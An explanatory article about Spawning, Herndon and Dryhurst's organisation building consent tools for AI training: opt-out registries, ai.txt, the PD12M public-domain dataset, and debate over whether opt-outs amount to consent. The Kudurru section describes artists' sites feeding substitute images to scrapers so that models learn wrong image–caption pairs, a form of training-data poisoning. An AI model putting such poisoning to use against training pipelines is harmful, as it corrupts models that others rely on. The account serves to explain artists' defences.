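# Spawning: Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst's consent tools for AI training

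## What is Spawning, and why did Herndon and Dryhurst found it?

Spawning is an organisation that makes tools for permitting or refusing the use of creative work in artificial intelligence (AI). Holly Herndon, an American composer and singer, and Mat Dryhurst, a British artist and technologist, launched it in September 2022 with two software developers, Jordan Meyer and Patrick Hoepner. Herndon and Dryhurst are married, live in Berlin and make most of their art together. In *Holly Herndon and Mathew Dryhurst* (2026), a profile for the French arts residency Villa Albertine, they describe Spawning's purpose as creating "a consent layer in AI training". By this they mean shared infrastructure that records people's permissions and passes them to AI developers, so that people don't have to contact each company separately.

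### Training data and permission

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, turns a typed description into a picture. The images, text or sound that a model learns from are called its training data, and for an image generator these are pictures with captions. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and the model uses the caption to help predict which noise to remove. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to correct for any error. After a very large number of rounds, the model can start with pure noise and a new caption and produce a new picture.

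The finished model is a file of numbers rather than a collection of pictures, but it can sometimes reproduce images it was trained on. In December 2022, VentureBeat reported on research that had found Stable Diffusion and other generators doing this. Removing one artist's influence from a model is difficult because that influence is spread across many numbers. The reliable way to do it is to train a new model without the artist's work, so permission matters most before training begins.

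Stable Diffusion's developers took their training images from LAION-5B, a public dataset compiled by the German non-profit LAION. Each of its roughly 5.8 billion entries consists of an image's web address and a caption, so anyone who trains on the dataset has to download the images from the sites that host them. Spawning's *ai.txt*, a post introducing one of its later tools, explains that artists who block scrapers today remain in the dataset because their links are already there, but that a developer could still check their wishes when downloading the images. Nobody did this for Stable Diffusion, whose training images came from the web "without consulting any rights holders for permission", according to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *Stability AI Plans To Let Artists Opt Out of Stable Diffusion 3*.

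An opt-in rule lets a developer train on a work only if its owner has agreed, while an opt-out rule allows training unless the owner has refused. In practice, the rules differ in how they treat owners who say nothing, which is nearly all of them in a dataset of 5.8 billion images. Rasin (2025), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, calls opt-out schemes "an empty promise to creators" and argues that they let technology companies keep exploiting unlicensed work on a massive scale while appearing to comply with the law.

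In an interview for The Ezra Klein Show's *‘Artificial Intelligence?’ No, Collective Intelligence* (2024), Herndon said that developers should have asked permission from the beginning. Since they had not, she said, Spawning would first try to establish a universal opt-out, and an opt-in economy could grow on top of it.

### Models made from people who agreed

Herndon and Dryhurst came to the question of consent through training models themselves. They began around 2016 (Herndon has also given the year as 2015), when a musician who wanted a model of singing had to collect the recordings first. Dryhurst told Input, in *This couple is launching an organization to protect artists*, that they decided to use only their own data or that of "people who consented". The decision was a matter of taste as well as principle, since Herndon had never liked to sample other people's records and made her own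 sounds. She told Scientific American, in *This musician built an AI clone of her voice*, that making her own dataset "just felt natural".

The first large result was *PROTO*, Herndon's 2019 album. She formed a vocal ensemble and used recordings of it to train a model that she, Dryhurst and the programmer Jules LaPlace named Spawn. When they fed Spawn a melody line, it returned the line in the ensemble's timbre. They also held public sessions in which audiences sang to train the model. Herndon told Orozco, in *A Q&A with Holly Herndon*, that the models rely on the "consenting input of thousands of voices". In an interview excerpted by REDEF, she called this "farm-to-table data". She told Klein that the project taught her how closely a model's output depends on what goes into it. Someone who only types prompts into a finished product can easily miss this.

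On 14 July 2021 Herndon released Holly+, a model of her own voice that others could use through what The Fader's *Holly Herndon announces new voice instrument and “digital twin” Holly+* (2021) described as a free website. Visitors uploaded a piece of music and received it back sung in a synthetic version of her voice. She and Dryhurst developed the voice with Voctro Labs, a Barcelona studio, which also helped them make a real-time version. When Dryhurst tested that version, Herndon heard her own voice with a British accent and had to leave the room.

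Holly+'s terms of use matter more for Spawning than its sound does. Vice reported that people could freely release what they made with Holly+ but needed permission to exploit it commercially. A decentralised autonomous organisation, whose members vote with blockchain tokens, decided whether to grant permission, and Herndon kept a veto. Dryhurst told the curator Hans Ulrich Obrist in an interview published in 2024 that the scheme shared profits "50-50 back to Holly". Herndon told Klein that it sold some works and made a small profit, enough to continue building tools.

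So the couple had a working example of opt-in, in which permission on agreed terms led to more use of a voice and some income for its owner. It was also about the easiest case possible, because Holly+ involved one recognisable voice and its owner controlled the model. The images in LAION-5B belong to an enormous number of people, many of them hard to identify, and developers could train on the images without asking the owners.

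Herndon also had a digital twin that, unlike Holly+, was made without her involvement. Anyone who typed her name into an image generator got a picture resembling her, because the models had learned from photographs of her online. For *CLASSIFIED*, a 2021 series of portraits, she and Dryhurst worked with Jordan Meyer on a technique to extract what public models had stored under her name, according to their text for the Whitney Museum. She told Orozco that the likeness looked like a promotional photograph because most pictures of her on the internet are promotional.

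Herndon and Dryhurst remained enthusiastic about the technology. In Herndon Dryhurst Studio's *Infinite Images and the latent camera* (2022), they described the "great pleasure" of working for months with OpenAI's first DALL·E, an earlier image generator. ArtReview's *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst* (2023) quotes Dryhurst as saying that he sees no conflict between excitement about machine learning and loyalty to artists.

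### Why spawning is not sampling

The organisation is named after the couple's term for generating new works with a model trained on existing ones. Herndon told Orozco that they coined "spawning" because people kept comparing the practice to sampling, which was a poor fit. A musician who samples copies part of a recording and changes what surrounds it, whereas a model trained on a singer's voice picks up its features and can then produce any number of songs that the singer never sang. She told Klein that spawning also differs because the model takes in the recording without reproducing it one to one, which leaves the practice in a legal grey area.

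In a January 2023 ArtReview essay, *AI Art and the Problem of Consent*, Dryhurst argued that a person piecing together a collage from snippets of older works is "fundamentally distinct" from the automated production of endless works in someone's style or likeness. He considered the automated production far more consequential and thought it called for new frameworks of consent and attribution.

A sample is a few seconds of a known recording, and the recording's owner can license it. A spawned song may contain no part of an existing recording. Dryhurst also reminded Obrist that nobody can copyright a voice, although other rights would stop someone else from selling a record under Taylor Swift's name. If singers have so little claim over the output, new consent rules have to cover the training data. Herndon did not think the older rules had served musicians well either. In an interview quoted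 by Surface, she said that many people "have been sampled and not been paid", and she saw even fewer legal restrictions on AI.

The contrast with copying is less clear than the couple suggest, because developers have to download a copy of every image they train on, and finished models occasionally reproduce one. Human artists also absorb other people's styles without asking. Klein put this to Herndon as the AI companies' defence. It is especially awkward for her because she prefers the phrase "collective intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and holds that creativity has always been collective. She answered that people should be free to experiment while those whose work makes the models possible are compensated.

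Dryhurst's emphasis on automation seems the better reply. A human imitator needs years of practice and is still only one person, whereas a released model gives everyone the same ability at once. That is a good reason for some new rule, but it doesn't show that the rule should be individual consent. Herndon's interest in collective ownership and payment partly suggests a different approach.

Dryhurst traced the problem to a decision about hyperlinks. In the 1960s the American computing pioneer Ted Nelson conceived Xanadu, a publishing network in which every link would run both ways. Readers could trace a quotation back to its source, and payment could follow the same path. Tim Berners-Lee took inspiration from Nelson for the World Wide Web but used one-way links, so a page can link to a picture without the picture's owner knowing. Anyone could now publish and republish media, which became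 separated from its sources. In Dryhurst's account, social networks then rewarded whoever drew the most attention to an idea over whoever came up with it, and AI companies collected the separated media as training data, which he called "the revenge of free media".

LAION-5B fits the story almost literally, because it is a list of one-way links to pictures whose owners were not notified. The website Have I Been Trained? lets artists look themselves up in that list, which makes up a little for the missing links back. But Nelson's two-way links would have recorded where a work came from, not whether its maker agrees to a given use. They would also stop at the model, since a generated picture carries no links to the images that shaped it.

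The essay rejects both positions that had divided arguments about online media: free culture, the view that people should be able to share and rework media with few restrictions, and what Dryhurst calls "rigid IP [intellectual property] protectionism". He did not want to limit experiments or entrench old law, and he did not believe that AI would replace artists, because people value art for social reasons that a copied style cannot satisfy. He worried that without consent, artists and those who use their work would never form relationships they might otherwise have had. Herndon calls her position between the two camps "the sexy middle ground", and the problem to be solved there "data manners". She puts more weight than he does on self-representation. She told Klein that people will want to shape how they appear in AI models, and she thought it untenable for them to have no say. Klein found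 this idealistic, given how much people had already put up with from social media.

### The launch, the founders and the money

Spawning opened on 14 September 2022, about three weeks after the release of Stable Diffusion. Users had discovered that adding "in the style of" and an artist's name to a prompt gave striking results, and the public was suddenly interested in where this ability came from. Herndon told Input that systems like DALL-E had made the conversation mainstream, "so now is a great time to intervene". She also wanted to explain the difference between spawning and sampling early, before the wrong comparison derailed the discussion. Dryhurst was concerned about living, mid-career artists with a distinctive style, rather than imitations of Rembrandt, who is dead and firmly established in the canon.

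Input described the new organisation as a partnership between the couple and the founders of the software studio WolfBear, Meyer and Hoepner. Later accounts differ on who founded it. Three months after the launch, VentureBeat credited only Dryhurst and Herndon. Herndon named all four to Klein in 2024, while the couple's Villa Albertine profile mentions Meyer but not Hoepner.

The plan centred on Source+, a free standard, then in beta testing, that would let visual artists, musicians and writers opt into or out of AI training. An artist would register a preference once, and Spawning would "serve or retract your data to all services on request", as Dryhurst put it. He did not want to police rights or get involved in what he called "copyright hell", so the scheme depended on developers choosing to cooperate. Dryhurst admitted to VentureBeat that anyone could still scrape the web, but he expected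 most people to use a few models from large organisations, and he saw no reason why those organisations would refuse to cooperate.

He also predicted that artists who opted in would eventually outnumber those who opted out, if the two sides could first establish "a common respect". Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, said much the same that December, expecting most people to opt in "for richer experiences". The prediction mattered because if most artists would agree once properly asked, developers would lose little by honouring the refusals, and a voluntary system could work. Holly+ gave some grounds for this hope, though Herndon had designed its terms herself and was already an enthusiast.

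Spawning raised a $3 million seed round led by the venture capital firm True Ventures and announced on 3 May 2023, according to StartupIntros, a database of start-up investments. StartupIntros also lists four individual backers: Balaji Srinivasan, Abhay Parasnis, Charlie Songhurst and an investor listed as Jacob.eth. BounceWatch's *Spawning* adds two crypto groups, Noise DAO and Seed Club. The couple had already turned to crypto for the governance of Holly+. VCBacked's *Spawning* lists the company's headquarters in Minneapolis.

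Venture investors expect a return, and artists were paying nothing. The founders' public statements came closest to an economic model a year later, when Herndon described to Klein a general-purpose AI model trained only on public-domain material. Artists could then opt in to having their own work refine that model, and earn money from it. She and Dryhurst outlined the same two-stage arrangement to Obrist. It would give contributors a way to be paid, but Spawning would earn money only if it took a share of those payments or charged developers for its role.

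## How did Spawning's tools let people refuse or permit training?

Spawning designed its first tools to work when a developer downloads pictures for a new round of training, because an artist's refusal can still take effect then. It later also began supplying pictures that developers could use without asking permission.

### From web page to trained model

When someone opens a web page, the browser first loads an HTML file, which contains the page's text and the addresses of its pictures, often with a short description of each one. The browser then fetches each picture separately from the server that stores it, which may belong to a different company.

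Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains how image datasets are built from archived web pages. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, stores the HTML of each page but not the pictures. Dataset makers extract the picture addresses and descriptions from these archives and remove duplicates and poor entries. LAION also downloaded the pictures to measure how well each one matched its text, then discarded them, according to LAION's *Questions, answered*. For developers who need to download the pictures again, LAION suggests a free program, img2dataset. It can download 100 million pictures in 20 hours on one machine, according to PyPI's *img2dataset*, the program's page in a public directory of Python software.

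Spawning calls this last step scraping. The scraper works down the list and goes straight to each picture's server without opening the page where the picture appeared. It therefore doesn't usually read robots.txt, the file in which a website tells automated visitors which pages they may read. An artist who blocks crawlers now is therefore too late for links already on the list. (Text is different. A language model can learn from the stored pages themselves, so a site that turns away the crawler also keeps its text out of training.)

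Developers could in principle go back to each site's robots.txt before downloading. Spawning objects that doing this for a billion links would take too much time and computing, but its own ai.txt also has to be looked up on every site, which weakens the objection. A better objection is that robots.txt rules are mostly about particular crawlers, so a site owner who wants to stay in search results has to learn of each new AI crawler and write a rule for it.

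Spawning concluded that refusals should attach to a picture's URL, the one thing a scraper always has, and that developers should check for refusals when they download the picture.

### Recording a refusal and checking it

Have I Been Trained? was the simplest tool to use. Visitors searched LAION-5B with words or an image, selected any of their own pictures that came up, and marked them as opted out. This worked for pictures on other people's websites, where an artist cannot install anything. But the tool covered only images, and only those already in LAION-5B, so a newly published drawing would not appear.

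The marked addresses went into the Do Not Train Registry, which people could also add to by registering a web domain or using a browser extension. Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* recommends that artists start by registering any domain they own. They had to prove ownership by writing from an official email address, and the registration then covered all the media files on the site, including later additions. After that they could search Have I Been Trained? for copies elsewhere, and finally use the browser extension to add works they came across on social media or other sites.

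Developers checked the registry through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. Spawning also gave them Data Diligence, a free Python package meant to make checking nearly effortless. Before downloading images, a developer gives the package a list of their URLs. The package sends the URLs to the registry in batches of up to 10,000, according to Spawning's source code, and returns those still available for training.

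Spawning's *datadiligence* package can also check for refusals that are visible only once the server has responded. A server sends a few lines of information, called HTTP headers, with each file, and these can include the instruction "noai". The art-sharing site DeviantArt adds such headers by default, and img2dataset also skips pictures that have them unless its user turns that setting off. A refusal can also be stored inside the picture file, in a kind of provenance record called C2PA metadata. *Datadiligence* lists all of these among its supported methods. The package was meant to let developers install one tool instead of keeping up with every new way to refuse.

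However, the registry check requires a key from Spawning. Spawning's *Quickstart* shows that without one, the package prints a warning, skips the check and approves every address. A developer who missed the warning could download pictures listed in the registry and believe they had passed the check.

Ai.txt was for people who run their own websites. Like robots.txt, it is a plain text file at the root of a site, but Spawning designed it for developers to read before they download media. Site owners can use it to permit or refuse training for each type of content. Dernium's *robots.txt + ai.txt*, a German web tool for checking such files, lists the types as text, images, audio, video and code. A photographer could offer her essays for training and withhold her photographs. Spawning's plugin for WordPress, the website-building software, let users make these choices with a set of switches.

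Because ai.txt works before the download, it also saves hosts money. A scraper that obeys a "noai" header discards the picture only after the host has paid to send it. Spawning puts this cost at thousands of dollars a month for large sites. Spawning's API passed on the permissions in ai.txt files along with those in the registry, though any developer could read the files directly. Developers didn't have to do either, and the plugin's terms of service tell users that Spawning "does not guarantee enforcement".

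### One illustration at three addresses

Suppose an illustrator publishes a drawing on her own website and uploads it to a portfolio platform, and a stranger then reposts it on a blog. A scraper treats the three copies as unrelated addresses, even though they show the same drawing. The illustrator controls only the server that hosts her own website.

| Copy of the drawing | robots.txt | ai.txt | Do Not Train Registry |
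|---|---|---|---|
| Her own website | She can turn crawlers away from the page, but scrapers usually don't read the file when they download the picture | Covers the drawing at download | One domain registration covers the whole site |
| Portfolio platform | Only the platform can change the file | Only the platform can add the file | She has to add the picture's address |
| Stranger's blog | Only the blogger can change the file | Only the blogger can add the file | She has to find the copy and add its address |

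Small differences in how a site works can change these answers. If the blogger had embedded the drawing from her website instead of copying it, the image's address would still be on her domain and her ai.txt would apply. Her robots.txt might still not help, because a crawler could pick up the link from the blog. If her website stored its pictures with an outside delivery service, as many do, the drawing would appear on her page but have an address on someone else's domain, so her domain registration would not cover it. The portfolio platform might protect its copy with "noai" headers, as DeviantArt does, but the platform decides whether to do so.

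So she needs a separate entry for the address of each copy hosted outside her own domain. If a second blogger copies the drawing, she has to search again. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and critic of AI companies' training practices, calls this kind of refusal "location-based" in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt outs* (2024). His first objection is that downstream copies are impossible to opt out.

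Spawning's statements about copies are not quite consistent. When it announced ai.txt, Spawning promised to automatically opt out exact duplicates found elsewhere. But in its post on scraping, written after Kudurru was in use, it conceded that there is no effective way to opt out every identical image, and that owners must register each location. Perhaps Spawning could match duplicates within datasets it had already indexed, but not across the web. Even that would miss cropped or resized copies, since they are no longer exact duplicates.

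An alternative is to put the refusal inside the file, so that it travels with the drawing. C2PA metadata does this, but when Spawning tested it, X and Pinterest both removed the metadata from uploaded pictures. It also does nothing for files already in circulation. Spawning compared its methods to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others might cover. The comparison is fair, but illustrators have to combine the methods themselves.

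### Kudurru

All of these methods rely on the developer to check. Spawning launched Kudurru in October 2023 to try to stop developers who didn't. Participating websites pooled the network addresses of machines that appeared to be scraping images. Once the network had identified a scraper, its members could block it or send it something other than the image it requested. WAMC's radio report *new tools help artists fight ai by directly disrupting the systems* (2023) mentions a raised middle finger and the music video for Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" as possible substitutes.

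A scraper working through LAION-5B takes only a few pictures from each of a very large number of sites, so site owners might need to pool their data to notice the same machine visiting many of them. The substitution works because the dataset doesn't control what an address returns. If the caption describes a cactus and the server sends a picture of a platypus, a model trained on the pair learns to associate the wrong image with the caption. Enough of these pairs could damage the model, which is why people call the technique poisoning.

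In July 2025, Dryhurst wrote that "we shut down global AI image training for 2 half-hour periods". HOLO's *Mat Dryhurst Resurfaces Prescient Data Defence Network* (2025) reports this statement without any separate measurement. This is a very large claim, because the network could respond only to requests for its own members' pictures. HOLO's accompanying image shows Kudurru shutting down img2dataset in early tests, so Dryhurst may mean that the network's responses made this widely used program fail altogether. Developers who used other software, or who already had pictures on their own disks, could have continued training. At img2dataset's advertised speed, a half-hour stoppage would prevent one machine from downloading about 2.5 million pictures, but it could download them later that day.

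### Source.Plus and the move to supply

Spawning opened an early version of Source.Plus, a library of images for AI training, in the week before 21 May 2024, according to *Source.plus* (2024) by Open Future, a European think tank that works on shared digital resources. Wider press coverage followed in June. The library began with nearly 40 million images that were in the public domain or carried a CC0 licence, by which creators waive nearly all their rights. Because Spawning hosted the files itself, developers could download them in bulk without scraping museums' servers, and Spawning knew exactly what each web address would return.

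In TechCrunch's *Spawning wants to build more ethical AI training datasets* (2024), Meyer described the project as a "universal 'opt-in' platform". This described the plan more than the opening collection, which included work by long-dead painters, whose permission wasn't needed, and photographs by naturalists who had given up their rights but may never have thought about image generators. Living artists would opt in through planned "premium collections", licensing their work for training and setting their own price per download.

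TechCrunch reported that Spawning would add a flat fee of "a tenth of a penny" per image and offer a $10 monthly subscription for managing private collections. Meyer contrasted the flat fee with the usual percentage split and said it would leave artists "the lion's share". Spawning would have earned only about $12,000 in fees from a developer who bought 12 million images, so the business needed enormous volume or another source of income. Spawning's *Announcing Source.Plus* also raised the possibility of donating to cultural institutions when people downloaded works those institutions had published.

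Hosting public-domain pictures avoids the problem of scattered addresses, but the host then has to know that each picture really is free to use. In *ai image clearance* (2024), Michael Weinberg, who writes about copyright and open culture, describes checking the first photograph he found on the Source.Plus home page, a view of a library reading room. Source.Plus had taken the CC0 label from Wikimedia Commons, where a user who has since vanished had uploaded the photograph from the stock site Pixabay. Pixabay's current licence is not CC0, but the site used CC0 for uploads before January 2019 and this one dated from 2016, so the label was probably right. Weinberg doubted whether a status that took so much work to confirm would be reliable across tens of millions of images.

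### The PD12M dataset

On 31 October 2024 Spawning released Public Domain 12M (PD12M), a selection of 12.4 million captioned images from the library. It was then the largest dataset of its kind drawn only from public-domain and CC0 material. Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) report in *Public Domain 12M* that they gathered about 38 million images to build it: 23.1 million from galleries, libraries, archives and museums, 11.3 million from Wikimedia Commons and 3.2 million from iNaturalist, a site where people share photographs of wildlife. For the two sites with public uploads, they waited two weeks between reading an image's details and collecting it, so that volunteer moderators could catch mistakes.

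They then set aside 8.7 million scans of documents and removed small images, near-duplicates, non-artistic nude photographs and derogatory material. A model trained on human ratings scored the remaining images for visual appeal, and they dropped the lowest-scoring half. They chose the final size to match Conceptual 12M, a popular dataset scraped from the web, so that researchers could swap one for the other without redesigning their training.

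The team also compared the images' addresses with the roughly two billion covered by the Do Not Train Registry and found no matches. By comparison, Hugging Face had found that 25.4% of the addresses in Conceptual Captions 3M, an older web-scraped dataset, were opted out. But the check, like the registry, identifies images only by address. If someone had wrongly uploaded our illustrator's drawing to Wikimedia Commons as CC0, the copy would have had a new address, and the check would have missed her refusal.

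Meyer and colleagues captioned the images with Florence-2, a model that describes pictures in words. Captioning about 29 million images took about 18 days on eight graphics processors. Machine-written captions kept personal details in the original descriptions out of the dataset, but they risked what the team calls "style leakage". A captioning model might attach a living painter's name to a similar-looking old landscape. An image generator trained on that caption would then respond to the painter's name without having been trained on the painter's work. The team therefore removed the names of artists who were alive after 1954, using a list compiled by the image-generation company Midjourney. They could not completely escape the practices they wanted to avoid, because Florence-2 was itself trained on copyrighted material and they knew of no captioning model that wasn't.

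Anyone can search PD12M on Source.Plus and flag an image for any reason. Spawning hides the image while reviewing it, then restores it or replaces it with a similar one from about 25 million spare images. Each item has a log of changes. Using similar replacements keeps the dataset stable enough for researchers to compare models trained at different times, which they can't do reliably with a list of links that decay. Open Future's *PD12M* (2024) praised the "exemplary level of transparency" about sources. Users raise complaints but Spawning's staff decide them, so the governance is less communal than the word "community" in Spawning's descriptions implies. Still, the company can correct the dataset only because it holds the files, and it can lawfully share them only because they are free of copyright. Spawning's *Responsible Dataset Creation and Governance* acknowledges that datasets of copyrighted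 pictures will keep relying on scraping for this reason.

### Public Diffusion and the paid collections

In 2024, Spawning began training an image generator, Public Diffusion, on PD12M. In Spawning's *A Fireside Chat with the Creators of Public Diffusion*, Nick Padgett, the chief technology officer, said that the company had intended to build this model from the start, but that the consent tools and the dataset had to come first. The plan followed the two-stage arrangement that Herndon had outlined to Klein and added a way to sell the results. Artists would fine-tune the model on their own work and sell the result on Source.Plus as a "style plug-in", setting the price and keeping most of the subscription money. Meyer said that artists would own what they made, since theirs would be the only copyrighted work in it.

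The dataset of old and donated pictures has large gaps. Meyer and colleagues warn that it over-represents Western cultures and earlier periods, and Meyer found only about ten corgis in it, too few for the model to learn what a corgi is. But he cited research suggesting that around 600 images are enough to teach a model a new concept. Living artists could therefore sell what the public domain lacks, as when a group of anime artists supplies a style missing from the base model. Padgett considered the absence of modern styles a strength, because nobody else's style would affect an artist's plug-in. The plan depends on customers paying for a plug-in to a limited model when more capable generators already imitated those styles.

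When Meyer and Padgett gave the interview, the model was only partly trained and a very small group of artists had just begun testing it. Meyer planned to release the model's numerical weights for anyone to use the following year, but Spawning does not appear to have done so. In June 2026, Spawning's Hugging Face page, where it had published its datasets, still listed no public models. TechCrunch had reported that Source.Plus would expand beyond free material by the end of 2024, but there is no sign that the paid collections opened either.

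## Did the opt-outs work, and do they amount to consent?

In December 2022 Spawning announced that Stability AI had agreed to exclude pictures that artists marked on Have I Been Trained? from the training data for its next image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.

### Eighty million refusals

Dryhurst told VentureBeat that Spawning had been talking to Stability AI and LAION for months and that both had been "immediately responsive". Emad Mostaque made clear that Stability was acting by choice. "There is no legal reason for this we believe," he wrote on Twitter, adding that he wanted to compare models trained on different datasets. The agreement therefore gave artists nothing to enforce, and the deadline depended on Stability's training schedule. Dryhurst said in MIT Technology Review's *Artists can now opt out of the next version of Stable Diffusion* (2022) that artists had "around a couple of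 weeks", but The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* reports that they had until 3 March 2023.

Spawning then announced that about 80 million works had been opted out. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that slightly more than 40,000 of these came through the website. Over 79 million came from platforms such as ArtStation, where artists show their portfolios, and large rights holders such as the stock-photo agency Shutterstock. Individuals searching for their own pictures thus accounted for about one opt-out in 2,000.

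The bulk refusals are also weaker evidence of what artists wanted. Each of the 40,000 came from a person who had found a picture and objected to its use, and Spawning says it reviewed every claim by hand. The Decoder reports that some partner platforms let their members choose, but others excluded pictures by default. A default exclusion protects artists who have never heard of Spawning, but it also decides for artists who might have agreed to training. So nobody knows how many artists the 80 million works represent, or how many of those artists made a decision.

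Stable Diffusion's training dataset contained over 2.3 billion images. The opt-outs covered about 3.5% of that number, and those made through the website covered fewer than two images in every 100,000.

### What Stability AI left out

The total kept growing after the deadline. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Stability's head of public policy, Ben Brooks, said the company would honour "over 160 million opt-out requests" in its upcoming training (Brooks 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*).

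Stability previewed Stable Diffusion 3 in early 2024. Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward* announced that Stability had removed the registry's images from the training data for this model and for Stable Cascade, another new image generator. Spawning called this "a huge win for rights holders". Tom's Guide's *StabilityAI reveals Stable Diffusion 3* also reported that Stability had used the registry. It put the number of images removed at over 1.5 billion but gave no source for the figure.

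That is more than nine times the figure Brooks had given seven months earlier. Registrations of whole domains might explain the increase. The number would also be plausible if Stability had started from all of LAION-5B and a quarter of the addresses in it were opted out, the share Hugging Face found in an older dataset. But the figure could equally be the size of the whole registry at the time, or include images that Stability removed for other reasons.

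Stability AI's technical documents don't settle whether the company removed opted-out images before training Stable Diffusion 3. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal et al., 2024), the company's paper on the model, describes filters that removed sexually explicit images, images with low predicted aesthetic scores, and duplicates before training. It lists no filter for opt-outs, and *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, which accompanied the first downloadable version in June 2024, doesn't mention them. On the download page, Stability AI wrote only that it had pre-trained the model on 1 billion images and used "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data".

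These omissions don't show that Stability ignored the registry. The filters in the paper were meant to prevent unwanted outputs, and the company could have checked permissions earlier, when it downloaded the images. But an artist could confirm that a picture had been left out only with a list of the training images, like the one that Have I Been Trained? searched for LAION-5B. Stability's descriptions of the new model included no such list. The European Open Source AI Index's *Stable Diffusion* entry, which covers the model's successor, Stable Diffusion 3.5, reports an unclear description of the training data and no training code.

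Prompting the model with an artist's name wouldn't have shown whether Stability kept its promise either, because a resemblance to the artist's work could come from copies at addresses that nobody had registered. The only evidence that Stability kept its promise is therefore statements by Stability and Spawning, and both had an interest in the agreement looking successful.

Even removing every opted-out work would have affected only new models. As Newton-Rex points out, nobody can recall an openly released model, so anyone who had downloaded an earlier Stable Diffusion could keep using it. He also warns that developers train new models on synthetic data, the output of older models that may have learned from opted-out works. Stability listed synthetic data among its sources for Stable Diffusion 3, so that model could have learned from opted-out works indirectly if any of the data came from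 a generator trained on them.

### Why other developers stayed away

In early 2024 Spawning named two partners, Stability AI and Hugging Face, and predicted that "other big model trainers will follow in their footsteps". Hugging Face is mainly a site where developers share models and datasets, so Stability was the only maker of a leading image generator known to have used the registry. In March 2023, OpenAI, Google and Midjourney offered artists no opt-out, according to *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough*, an article in the newsletter Normal Tech (then called AI Snake Oil).

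Google and Meta later began setting up their own opt-out procedures. Spawning considered this the worst outcome for artists, who would have to follow a different procedure for every company and still could not reach smaller developers and individual researchers. A shared registry avoids what Dryhurst called "whack-a-mole". It also spares artists from having to keep up with new crawlers, a burden that is one of Newton-Rex's objections to existing opt-outs.

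That advantage depends on developers consulting the registry. Dryhurst admitted that Spawning had "no false confidence" that complete enforcement was possible, but he argued that it was doing developers a favor "so they can focus on the science". Checking was free and easy, yet most large developers didn't do it, which suggests that inconvenience was never the main obstacle. A company that honoured refusals gave up training images that its competitors kept, and Mostaque, for one, believed that no law required companies to honour them.

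### The cost of refusing

Normal Tech's article appeared within days of Spawning's announcement and argued that opt-outs shift a developer's costs onto artists. The article supposes that artists wanted to remove 100 million images, that each took one minute, and that an artist's time was worth $15 an hour:

100,000,000 minutes ÷ 60 × $15 = $25 million

This was about a quarter of all the money Stability AI had raised, and it would have paid for removing less than 5% of the training images, work the artists would have done unpaid.

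The calculation assumes a hypothetical campaign in which individuals do all the work. In practice, platforms handled nearly all the opt-outs in bulk, and only 40,000 works were removed through the website. At the same rate, those would have cost artists about $10,000 in time. Normal Tech draws a different conclusion from the same numbers. It argues that if organisations acting for artists made nearly all the refusals, the problem is collective, and developers can't solve it by handing responsibility to individuals. It blames developers, not Spawning, for profiting from the models without building the infrastructure to run them fairly.

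Spawning acknowledged that the process was slow. When the opt-out window for Stable Diffusion 3 closed, it was still working on a way to remove many of an artist's images at once. Domain registration later reduced the effort for artists with their own sites, but it did little for people whose work was mostly elsewhere.

Newton-Rex uses his own career to show how large that remaining task can be. He has published music on MySpace, Bebo, SoundCloud, Facebook, X and his own website, and on Spotify through more than one distributor. Two companies have published his sheet music, and other groups have recorded his pieces and shared them online. He would need to find and register all of these, then do the same for everything he publishes in future.

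He also considers an obvious fix: a central registry that stores the works themselves, with software that scans training datasets for matches. He argues that the software would miss altered copies, bootleg concert recordings and screenshots of articles, and could also miss cover versions of songs. Spawning's reply to the problem of copies was that artists could at least register the ones they found on other people's sites.

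Artists can benefit from even a partial removal of their work from an image generator's training data, so Newton-Rex goes too far in concluding that opt-outs give them only "the illusion of control". A model trained on fewer of a painter's pictures paired with the painter's name has less to learn the style from, and The Decoder expected that Stable Diffusion 3 might no longer reproduce some artists' styles by itself. But The Decoder also noted that users could increasingly tune the model with their own images, and the registry had no influence over that tuning.

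### Whether silence counts as agreement

Karla Ortiz, an artist and board member of the Concept Art Association, objected to the agreement as soon as Spawning announced it. She told MIT Technology Review that under an opt-out "every single artist in the world is automatically opted in". She wanted Stability to destroy its database and every model trained on artists' work. Other critics compared the scheme with the EU's data protection law, under which consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". That definition governs personal data rather than copyright, but it reasonably describes what people ordinarily mean by consent, which an artist who has never heard of LAION-5B hasn't given.

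Dryhurst presented the service as a way to supplement legislation or make up for its absence. That is a good reason to let people opt out in the meantime, but it doesn't mean the owners of the remaining images have consented.

Low opt-out rates may mean that most owners did not mind AI training on their work, and they might seem to support Dryhurst and Mostaque's prediction that opt-ins would come to outnumber opt-outs. When AudioSparx, a music library, let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, only 10% did. Newton-Rex thinks such figures mainly reflect ignorance. He cites the online course company Udemy, where many teachers learned of an opt-out window only after it had closed, and a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% of whom said that AI developers must ask permission.

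The evidence favours Newton-Rex, though neither number tests the prediction directly. The AudioSparx members were responding to a specific deal, and some may have stayed in because they hoped to earn money from it. The people polled were answering a question of principle, and someone who insists on being asked may still say yes. Spawning had launched a verified opt-in for artists by March 2023, which could have provided a direct test, but the totals reported then included only refusals.

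The opt-outs gave some people a way to say no, and Stability says it honored their requests. Developers could still use everyone else's work without asking.

### Adoption and present status

Few large news publishers have taken up ai.txt. In 2026 the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, found the file on the sites of 4 of 502 publishers, or 0.8%. They were Benin Web TV, Rio Times and two Danish newspapers, *Politiken* and *Ekstra Bladet*. The IPTC recorded only whether the file existed, so some of the four may be permitting training. ai.txt may also be more common on the sites of illustrators and photographers, whom Spawning first set out to help.

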